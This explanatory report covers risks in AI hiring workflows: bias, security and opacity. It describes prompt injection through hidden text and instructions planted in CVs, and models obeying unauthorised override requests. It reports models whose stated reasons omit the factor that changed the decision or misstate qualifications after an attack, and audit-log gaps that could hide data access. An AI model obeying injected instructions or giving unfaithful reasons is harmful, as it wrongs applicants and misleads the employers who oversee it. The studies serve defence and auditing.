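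Cheating might also put some groups at a disadvantage. Baxi and colleagues suggest that applicants with less access to career coaching or AI tools may lose out, but the CVs in their study did not represent different groups. Zhang and colleagues' regional rates give a rough idea of how large the disadvantage could be. Even if hidden text always secured an interview, the difference between 1.29% and 1.01% would add at most 0.28 percentage points to the gap between applicants in Asia and North America.

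The unfairness to honest applicants could be much larger. If an employer interviews two of every hundred applicants, and one of the hundred hides text that always gets them an interview, cheats would take half the interviews. Real screening systems are probably harder to fool, but there are no published figures on how often hidden text succeeds.

### Applicants whom a detector wrongly accuses

An employer might respond by rejecting every applicant a detector flags. If about 14% of flags are wrong, roughly 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants did nothing dishonest. Zhang and colleagues found that common causes of false flags were decorative text in a background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file-conversion software, and unusual headers or footers. General-purpose detectors did worse on a test set of 10,000 CVs. Two missed at least 93% of the hidden text, and another flagged more than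 90% of the CVs, nearly all of them wrongly.

These mistakes could affect some groups more than others. People who use free templates or convert their files from another format may be more likely to trigger a false alarm, and these habits could vary with income or country. Uneven false alarms might explain part of the regional differences, since wrong flags amount to about 0.17% of all CVs in the shorter dataset and the gap between Asia and North America is 0.28 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not report false alarms by group, and they warn employers against using the group differences to prejudge applicants. HireEZ already runs both of the study's detectors in its products. To find out whether the detectors treat applicants equally, an employer would have to check a sample of flagged CVs from each group by hand.

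## How does opacity hide biased decisions and breaches?

An employer who checks a hiring agent's decisions by hand will probably start with the reasons the agent gave. If an applicant's name changed the decision, those reasons may well not mention it, so the bias tends to stay hidden. Someone investigating a leak would start with the trace, the software's record of what the agent did. The trace is little help if the software never recorded which files the agent opened, and the breach then tends to go unnoticed too.

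### Reasons that omit what changed the decision

This problem is older than today's agents. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' explanations for stereotyped answers often did not mention the stereotype.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for the same thing in hiring.

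One study gave models 111 CVs from the IT sector, changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

In simple tests, these instructions almost eliminated the gaps between groups. Adding realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, brought the gaps back. Given details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same CVs. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

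The researchers then searched the models' written justifications for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a GPT-4o review, and found none. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, but none of the reasoning mentioned this.

In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same engineering degree and long career in military and government IT. It wrote of both that this background might not suit a technology company and that the CV looked unpolished. But it wrote that Williams's skills would transfer, while the same weaknesses ruled Baker out. A recruiter who read only Baker's rejection would find a plausible argument based on his CV. The candidates differed in both race and gender, so this pair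 cannot show which mattered or rule out chance.

### Finding the hidden factor

Karvonen and Marks found the gaps with a counterfactual test, which compares a decision with the one the model makes when a single detail is different. An employer could test its hiring workflow for gender bias like this:

1. Take 1,000 applications and make two copies of each, identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's.
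2. Run each copy separately and record whether the workflow offers an interview.
3. Count the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose only the woman gets an interview in 40 pairs, and only the man in 20. Women's interview rate is then (40 − 20) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, higher.
4. Check whether chance could explain the difference. If the name had no effect, the 60 changed decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, gives (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

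This test works because it does not rely on the model's own explanation. Each reason in an explanation may be true, while the bias lies in how heavily the model weighs it. A reader with one explanation has nothing to compare it with, but the test shows how the model treated an otherwise identical applicant.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for hidden factors so that nobody had to guess them in advance. A language model read 30 applications and proposed details that might affect decisions. It then wrote versions of each application with and without each detail, and the researchers compared the decisions of seven models. They called a factor "unverbalized" if it had a statistically significant effect but the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

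The table shows the largest hidden effects they reported, in percentage points.

| Decision | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 1,336 | 5.1 for women (Claude Sonnet 4) | 5.1 for Black applicants (QwQ-32B) | 4.0 for Spanish ability (QwQ-32B) |
| Loan | 2,500 | 2.8 for women (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 6.0 for minorities (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4.8 for proficient English (Gemma 3 27B) |
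| University place | 1,500 | 6.0 for women (QwQ-32B) | 5.8 against White-sounding names (Gemma 3 12B) | None reported |

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased and to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases they tested. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their hiring effects as lower bounds because their strict thresholds exclude borderline results. The thresholds probably caused them to miss some factors, but can also exaggerate the effects that pass, since a factor is more likely to pass when chance makes its effect look larger. About a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero.

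A changed decision does not prove bias in an individual case either. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The published significance level implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of those changes may have been due to chance, in which case religion was not a reason the model could have reported. The test can show that religion affected the overall approval rate, but not which applicants it affected.

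### What a counterfactual test misses

A test that changes only names cannot detect a bias triggered by something else in the application. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs without names, written for jobs in Singapore. The researchers added languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested a gender and one of four ethnicities. The models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages revealed the most about ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity with all the details present, but only 0.130 without the languages. A name swap would also miss a penalty for employment gaps, because both copies would have the same gap.

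The result also depends on which output the tester examines. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary and recommend jobs for 2,484 people, each presented as a man and as a woman. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the models recommended managerial jobs to men and women at only slightly different rates. An employer who checked only the job recommendations could miss most of the bias.

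Those salary gaps have more than one cause, since the researchers also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When both had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Names can also hint at other things, such as income and education, so even changing only the name may not isolate the effect of race or gender.

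Small tests can miss effects of this size. In a test of 100 loan applications at the rates implied by the religion example, about nine decisions would change in one direction and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes that a test without significant findings does not show that a model is neutral. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) adds that names can alter the wording of CV summaries in rare cases that small audits overlook, and that these changes can affect later hiring decisions.

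A model may treat groups of candidates similarly in a simple test but differently in use. Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 2 points in Karvonen and Marks's simple setting and by 11 points when they added company details. An employer should therefore test the whole workflow with its real instructions, and decide separately whether any difference is justified.

### Breaches that leave an incomplete record

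Counterfactual tests do not help much with breaches, because an investigator needs to know what an agent actually did. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant involved in EchoLeak, had a flaw that left some of this evidence out of its audit records. Microsoft says these records include the files, emails and other resources Copilot used to produce an answer, but in July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that some files were missing.

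Copilot's audit log could omit access to a file when an employee asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it, as Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He calls the resulting log empty, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says it recorded the conversation but lacked the file's name.

Copilot could still read only what the employee had permission to read. But an employee about to join a competitor could have used it to extract the contents of confidential files without leaving the usual evidence. Korman found the flaw by accident while testing a product, so ordinary requests may also have produced incomplete records.

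Missing records can delay the detection of a leak because security software often searches records for suspicious patterns, such as one person opening hundreds of confidential files. If the file names are absent, the software may not raise an alarm, and the company may learn of the leak only when the information appears elsewhere. Even then, it may not be able to tell which files the employee read, when the leak began or whose personal data was exposed, so it would have trouble deciding whom to warn.

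Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. When Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the request afterwards, the audit record listed the files. The fix did not restore entries missing from older records, and Korman reports that Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers. Microsoft also declined to list the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities because it rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". This was consistent with the policy in Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) of listing critical flaws in cloud services even when customers need not act.

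OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes undetected access to data as possible but not confirmed. The lack of confirmed victims is weak reassurance, because the flaw would have hidden the evidence needed to identify them.

A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the system did not record four kinds of change to an agent's settings. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the new version. They could then have questioned it anonymously and extracted its data. The company would have had no record of the changed settings or the conversations.

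Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the problem in September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and fixed all four kinds of record by October, but in November Datadog found that two had become unreliable again. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the new problem. A company that confirmed in October that its records were complete could therefore have had incomplete records a month later.

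### Known problems can persist

Opacity hides biased decisions and breaches but does not cause them, and people can also leave a known problem uncorrected. Security researcher Michael Bargury publicly demonstrated the Copilot flaw at a conference in August 2024, a year before Microsoft fixed it, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. This delay does not show how long any breach went unnoticed.

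More open reasoning does not necessarily make decisions fairer either. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues write that Grok's underlying biases still exist, but their method did not test the effect of factors that a model often cited, so it did not establish this for many of them. A lender would still need a counterfactual test to find out whether the background affected the decision.

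Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In Karvonen and Marks's tests that included details about Meta, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation could increase disparities in some models and settings. An employer that adds explanations to its hiring workflow should therefore repeat its fairness tests.

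## How do small risks add up over the steps of a workflow?

An employer can find only a small problem at each step of its hiring workflow and still have a large problem overall. Small differences between groups multiply from one stage to the next. Every extra step also gives an attacker another opening and the logging software another chance to miss something. How quickly the risks grow depends on whether steps fail independently or together. The hiring figures in this section are illustrative, not measurements.

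### Bias across four stages

Suppose the workflow can reject applicants at four stages: a check of minimum requirements, the scoring of summaries, an online skills test and a final ranking. A thousand men and a thousand equally qualified women apply. Each stage passes 60% of the men who reach it and 54% of the women, so women pass at 0.9 times the men's rate.

| After this stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Women's rate divided by men's |
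|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements check | 600 | 540 | 0.90 |
| Scoring | 360 | 292 | 0.81 |
| Skills test | 216 | 157 | 0.73 |
| Final ranking | 130 | 85 | 0.66 |

The last ratio, 0.9⁴ = 0.656, is well below the four-fifths guideline commonly used in the US, although each stage meets that guideline when tested alone. In the 2024 edition of its guidelines, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) explains that federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a disadvantage that the employer then has to justify. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few applicants.

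Under the guidelines, agencies should also look at the whole selection process first, and usually leave the individual stages alone if the total shows no adverse impact. An employer that buys four tools from four suppliers therefore can't rely on a separate certificate for each tool showing that it meets the guideline. Checking only the total could also miss a stage that disadvantages women if another stage disadvantages men by the same amount.

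The EEOC planned to rescind the guideline in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The law behind the guideline would remain, so applicants could still sue over a procedure that disadvantages their group without a business need. But a separate proposal would end employers' duty to keep the records that allow comparisons by race and sex, without which they could not calculate the ratio.

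### Breaches and gaps over twenty steps

Suppose the workflow takes twenty steps to process one application, and each step has a 1% chance of a security breach. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all twenty are safe is 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, so the chance of at least one breach is about 18%. If the software records each step with 95% reliability, the chance of a complete trace is only 0.95²⁰ = 0.358, or about 36%.

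In practice, some steps would be riskier than others. The step that opens the CV reads text written by a stranger, while the one that checks the recruiters' calendar may not. A 1% risk per step is also very high, since an employer with 2,000 applicants would see breaches in about 360 applications. But much smaller risks still add up. At one in 10,000 per step, a single application has a 0.2% chance of a breach, yet the chance of at least one breach in the 40,000 steps for all 2,000 applicants is 98%.

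A breach would be hardest to investigate if it left an incomplete trace. If breaches and gaps in the trace are unrelated, the original figures give a chance of 0.182 × 0.642, or about 12%, that an application has both. The chance rises to 18% if every breach also leaves a gap in the trace.

That comparison understates the difference, because most random gaps would fall at harmless steps. With random gaps, the chance that a given step is both breached and missing from the trace is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which adds up to about 1% over twenty steps. If whoever causes a breach always removes the record of it, the chance over twenty steps is again 18%. Such removal is plausible where one account can both run an agent and change its logging, as an editor's account could in Copilot Studio.

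### When steps share a cause

Steps in the same workflow seldom fail independently. If one model runs every step, a planted instruction that works at one step will probably work at others. If the agents share a memory, a false note about an applicant can affect every step that reads it. If they share one set of credentials, an intruder who gets in at the scoring step can also open the mailbox and the calendar.

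A shared cause can make breaches rarer but worse. If each of the twenty steps has a 1% risk of a breach and they all fail together or not at all, the chance of any breach is 1%, compared with 18% if they fail independently. Both cases average 0.2 breached steps per application, but an application with a breach has 1.1 breached steps on average when failures are independent and all twenty when the cause is fully shared. Similarly, if a single logging service records either everything or nothing, 95% of applications have a complete trace and the other 5% have none. Investigators can often work around one missing step, but they can't work around an empty log.

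Bias may also accumulate less when the stages share a cause. If all four stages of the hiring workflow reject women with the same kind of career gap, the first stage removes most of them, leaving few for the later stages to reject. The overall ratio might then stay close to 0.9. It falls to 0.656 only if each stage also disadvantages women who got through the earlier ones, for example because the summariser omits their licences and the skills test uses examples that are more familiar to men.

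Shared causes of error do the most damage when they affect the agents that check decisions. Suppose two agents review each decision and each misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss the same error 1% of the time. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spots, that figure could be as high as 10%, and the second agent would add expense without catching any errors the first one missed.

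### How far a planted value travels

The calculations above assume that later agents do not correct or dilute an earlier agent's fault. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured how often they do so when one agent expresses a strong attitude, such as support for national security. The study used 56 values from a psychological survey. For each value, an agent read the answers of five other agents and then answered ten yes-or-no questions. The researchers had prompted some of the five to strongly endorse or reject the value.

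Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

y = βx̄ + c,

where x̄ is the average score of the answers the agent read and y is the score of its own answers. With a β of 0.5, a two-point shift in what the agent reads moves its own answers by one point. Averaged over the 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, so agents usually passed on only part of what they received.

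If β stayed the same at each step, a fraction βⁿ of a shift would remain after n steps. For values with a β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, about 94%, 21% and 2% would remain after three steps. Liu and colleagues tested three such values in a system where groups of five agents passed their answers to the next five. The results broadly fitted this pattern, as the shift lasted for the value with the highest β and faded quickly for the one with the lowest.

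Simple arithmetic worked less well when only one agent was affected and the researchers varied the connections between agents. They tried to predict the final effect from β, the share of final agents that the affected agent could reach, and the number of other agents it took input from. Their formula explained only 12% of the variation across 144 combinations of value, layout and position. A company therefore can't learn much about a whole workflow by testing one agent and multiplying the result.

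The experiment closest to a deployed workflow used three agents to write short opinion pieces on topics such as remote work. A planner made an outline, a drafter turned it into an article and a reviser polished it. All three ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In half of the 36 runs, the researchers told only the planner that it strongly held one of two values, either national security or detachment from worldly concerns. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text endorsed the value, from 1 to 7.

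| Value | Planner told to hold it? | Outline | Draft | Final article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | No | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment | Yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | No | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | Yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The planted values survived almost intact, although neither later agent was told about them. The test made this likely because Liu and colleagues chose two values with a high β (0.99 and 0.81), the drafter was instructed to follow the outline, and the reviser was instructed not to add new claims. The outlines also started at the top of the scale, so the test could not have detected growth like that in Li, Gao and Wang's chains of judging agents.

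The hiring workflow is a similar chain, but neither value planted in the experiment was a prejudice against a group. The experiment therefore shows how a slant can pass along a chain, but it doesn't measure how much discrimination to expect at the end.

### Inherited errors in deployed workflows

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, studied ordinary errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or entering a wrong value, in three workflows that one organisation used for customer service, data analysis and document processing. They ran 450 test cases based on past queries, used GPT-4o to score each step, and mapped which steps relied on output from others. By their count, 63% of step failures came from a problem in an earlier step.

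That share is approximate because the method counts a step's failure as inherited whenever a step that fed directly into it also failed, even if the two mistakes were unrelated.

Even so, the figure allows a rough test of whether steps fail independently. Human experts rated 987 steps from 150 of the runs and judged 195 steps, about one in five, to be failures. If those failures were independent, about three-quarters of the runs would contain at least one. If 63% were inherited, only about 72 failures started on their own, and they would affect roughly 40% of runs. Assuming independence in these workflows would therefore overestimate how many runs go wrong and underestimate how many steps fail in each of those runs.

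Guo and colleagues distinguish nine types of error, of which loss of information between steps had the largest effect on later steps. The missing nursing licence is an example.

Checking only the final output detected 41% of the failing steps, compared with 67% when GPT-4o scored each step separately and 89% when it also considered how the steps depended on one another. A workflow can recover from a failed step and still produce a good result, so the final check did not necessarily miss 59% of bad results. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and newer models may fail less often.

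### What interrupts the build-up

Correcting an early mistake can prevent many later ones. Guo and colleagues took 30 failed runs, replaced the output of the step they held responsible with a correct version, and evaluated the later steps again. The correction confirmed their diagnosis in 26 runs, and the average score for later steps rose by 2.3 points on a five-point scale. Some of that gain may come from the scoring method, because GPT-4o also saw the improved input when it scored the steps.

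A check works best if it uses something the first agent did not. A checking agent could read the original CV instead of the summary, or an employer could add a conventional statistical predictor. Adding such a predictor greatly reduced the effect of tampering in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Retries help with random faults. If a database request fails 5% of the time and the software detects each failure, retrying once cuts the failure rate to 0.25%, provided the two attempts are independent. Retrying does not remove a bias that the model shows every time, and it gives a planted instruction a second chance to work.

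The timing of a check matters most when a step is hard to reverse. In the twenty-step example, a single final check that catches 80% of breaches would leave a 3.6% chance of an undetected breach. Equally good checks after every step would leave about the same chance, 3.9%. But by the time of the final check, a file may already have reached a stranger. The employer can withdraw a mistaken rejection while interview places remain, but it cannot recall a leaked file, so it should check before sending anything outside the company.

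Employers often rely on a person for the last check, but this may help less than they expect. Suppose a recruiter replaces the final ranking in the four-stage example and passes men and women at the same 60% rate, but never sees the 843 women whom the earlier stages rejected. About 130 men and 94 women would then get interviews, a ratio of 0.73, which is still below four-fifths.

The recruiter may also be less fair after seeing the agent's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), found that biased hiring recommendations from a language model altered people's own decisions. If the recommendations led this recruiter to pass women at 0.9 times the men's rate, the number of women interviewed would fall back to 85, the same as without a recruiter. A recruiter would provide a more independent check by judging a sample of all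 applications, including rejected ones, before seeing any scores.

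## What did a test of one hiring system for all three risks find?

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested one CV-screening system design for bias, unauthorised influence and unreliable reasons. Candidates' names had no measurable effect in three of the four models, but the order in which candidates appeared had a large effect. The models often obeyed users who had no authority to change a decision, until the researchers spelled out who had that authority. Whenever an attack changed a decision, the recorded reasons were also faulty.

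### The design and the CVs

The design separates evidence, evaluation, permissions and records. The CV supplies evidence but has no authority to change the rules. A language model compares that evidence with the job requirements. The surrounding software identifies the user and gives the model that user's permissions. For example, a recruiter may ask for an assessment, while an administrator may also waive a requirement. The record includes the decision, a finding on each qualification and the reasons, so a reader can later tell whether a candidate had a qualification or somebody waived it. The test covered the model's part of this design, but not a login system or a complete record-keeping system.

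The test used 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a CV with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. The researchers then made 14 variants of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, making 210 CVs in total, including the originals. Experts who compared pairs of these CVs agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time. Four downloadable models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) then assessed each CV 20 times.

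The researchers asked the models for decisions in six formats: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four. The 0–100 scores were more sensitive to differences between CVs than the yes-or-no answers. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a CV, its average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. But Nemotron shortlisted the weaker CV less often in only two jobs, and MiniMax in five. MiniMax's score for one backend engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted the CV every time. A yes-or-no answer that stays the same when three qualifications are missing would probably not change because of a small bias either, so the 0–100 scores made the researchers' name tests more informative.

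### Little effect of names, except in one model

The first test of names compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. There was no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting across 80 versions of each CV.

Individual scores could still differ widely. When a CV lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 with the complete CV. The researchers picked out such pairs after seeing the results, and the differences went in both directions, so they are not evidence of caste bias, but they suggest that an applicant can lose 20 points for no reason related to the job.

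The second test used 400 first names associated with men and women from five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian. Three models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron showed 29. Nemotron's median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Both scores are well above 56, the cutoff that best matched Nemotron's yes-or-no answers, so the gap might not affect shortlisting. It would matter if the employer interviewed only the top scorers. Roy and colleagues report "little or no bias" in any of the models in their introduction, which understates the differences found in Nemotron's scores.

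The models did reproduce stereotypes when asked to invent names for people in different jobs. At most 0.24% of the orthopaedic surgeons had women's names, compared with at least 91% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. A model can therefore produce strongly stereotyped names for a job without applying the same stereotype when it scores a detailed CV.

### Why other name tests disagree

Several earlier studies did find differences by name, though not always in the same direction. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that three models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests. Much like a search engine, these models converted CVs and job descriptions into vectors and selected the closest matches, rather than writing assessments.

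The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The age of the model may also matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would offer applicants a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that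 models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suggested that developers' efforts to correct bias might be why.

The model's age cannot explain everything, because studies of GPT-3.5 alone disagree. Gao and colleagues found that it accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a study of about 361,000 invented CVs in which GPT-3.5 scored women about 0.45 points out of 100 higher than men. The first study asked the model for a yes or no, and the second asked for a score. They also used different CVs and may have used different versions of the model.

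*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the form of the question matters. Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman, swapping the names so that each CV appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs separately, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible.

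Forcing a model to pick one candidate can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared CVs that differed only in a section hinting at ethnic background. When they did not allow ties, a comparison with Anglo candidates produced a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths guideline. The gap disappeared when they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

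*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) provides the best support for Roy and colleagues' finding. The researchers fixed their main test before collecting data, then had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate, accept and rank people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons by name showed a significant gap after correcting for the number of tests. The models usually identified a comparison of identical applications as a fairness test, which might have led them to show less bias. But when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time and still showed no significant gap.

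Roy and colleagues used only one basic CV for each job, so they could easily have missed a gap as small as the one percentage point that Gao and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3.1.

Names are also only one sign of a person's background. Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, found no significant effect when they changed the names in Indian interview transcripts. But anonymised Indian transcripts scored lower than British ones, which they linked to features such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in Keita and colleagues' salary test, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap between men and women. Gendered descriptions accounted for the rest. A screening system could therefore pass Roy and colleagues' name tests and still penalise the way some applicants write.

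### The order of candidates

All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. The researchers conclude that the weaker CV was more likely to win in that order, but some of these cases may have been ties, which the models could also declare. In comparisons of four CVs, the strongest did best when it came last.

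Other studies found the opposite preference. The models in Rozado's study chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for whoever came first. The strength of the preference also varies between models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models compare two texts in both orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 53% of pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 24%.

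An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first or last candidate has an advantage. It could run every comparison in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie, but a model that reversed 53% of its verdicts would then leave more than half of the comparisons tied. Order effects are not in themselves a bias against any group, but they could become one if, for example, an employer listed candidates alphabetically, because some groups' surnames cluster at one end of the alphabet.

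### Requests from people without authority

To test security, Roy and colleagues had an ordinary user ask the four models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time on average when their instructions contained only the hiring rule and did not say who could change it. This result therefore does not show that models ignore permissions they have been given.

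Adding permissions accounted for most of the drop in compliance, reducing it to 6% whether the instructions barred everyone from changing the rule or allowed only certain users to do so. The software also marked the user's request by replacing the spaces between words with a symbol, which helps the model distinguish the request from its own instructions. This reduced compliance further, to about 1%.

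A system that refused every request would also be secure, but it would prevent administrators from making legitimate exceptions. With both permissions and marking, three of the four models obeyed every authorised request. GPT-OSS-120B obeyed no unauthorised requests, even when a user falsely claimed to be an administrator.

The researchers also placed instructions inside CVs, as some real applicants have done. These instructions demanded a place on the shortlist, claimed that a manager had approved an exception, or told the model to accept related experience in place of a required qualification. The paper's introduction says that protection reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but does not say for which model.

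The headline figures cannot describe all four models. Nemotron kept following instructions in CVs even when the researchers warned it not to and marked the CV text, while GPT-OSS-120B followed none once it had a warning. The warning and marking together greatly reduced compliance in MiniMax and DeepSeek, so the headline figures probably come from one of those two. An employer that used the same protection with Nemotron could not expect the same result.

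### Reasons that no longer match the CV

Roy and colleagues then checked whether attacks made the models' reasons inconsistent with the CV, the hiring rule or the user's permissions. They examined 2,191 cases in which the model had originally decided against what the attacker wanted. The table combines these results with the findings on names and on instructions in CVs.

| Model | Significant differences by name | Instructions in CVs, after warning and marking | Decisions the attack reversed | Newly faulty reasons when the decision held |
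|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | None | Obeyed much less often | 42 of 533 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | Obeyed much less often | 24 of 630 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 29 | Still obeyed | 19 of 411 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | Never obeyed | 8 of 617 | 0 of 609 |

The model's reasons became faulty in all 93 cases where it reversed its decision. This is not very surprising, because the CV had not changed and nobody had authorised an exception. If the original decision was right, the model had to either misdescribe the CV or the permissions to justify the new one, or give reasons that contradicted it.

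In one example, a user's request changed the decision from reject to shortlist, and the model also changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met". A recruiter who read only the record would see a qualified candidate. Software could detect a decision that contradicts its stated reasons, but detecting this kind of false record requires checking the record against the CV.

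An attack can also corrupt the record without changing the decision, though this happened in only eight of the 2,098 cases (0.4%) where the decision stayed the same. An employer that investigated only changed decisions would miss the corrupted records. The false finding might matter later, for instance if another agent used the record to consider the candidate for a different job.

New problems appeared in only 101 of the 2,191 cases (4.6%), nearly all after a successful attack, despite the abstract's claim that decisions and reasons "often diverge". The check could not show that the remaining reasons were true, because it compared them with the CV and the rules, not with the computation that produced the decision. Counterfactual tests of other models have shown that reasons can fit the CV and still leave out the fact that the candidate's name affected the score.

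### One design, but separate tests

MiniMax and DeepSeek both passed the name tests, yet attackers could change some of their decisions and leave a false record, so an employer should not rely on a bias test alone. Roy and colleagues measured only one interaction, the link between security and opacity. They did not repeat the name tests during an attack or check whether marking the text changed how the models scored different groups. They call for studies that test accuracy and security together on the same set-up.

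The permissions also don't stop an authorised user from discriminating. An administrator could tell the system to exclude a qualified candidate, and a system that obeyed would pass the security test. If the administrator did this only to women, the system would be biased in practice even if names didn't affect its scores. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers whether a system respects authority, not whether people use it fairly.

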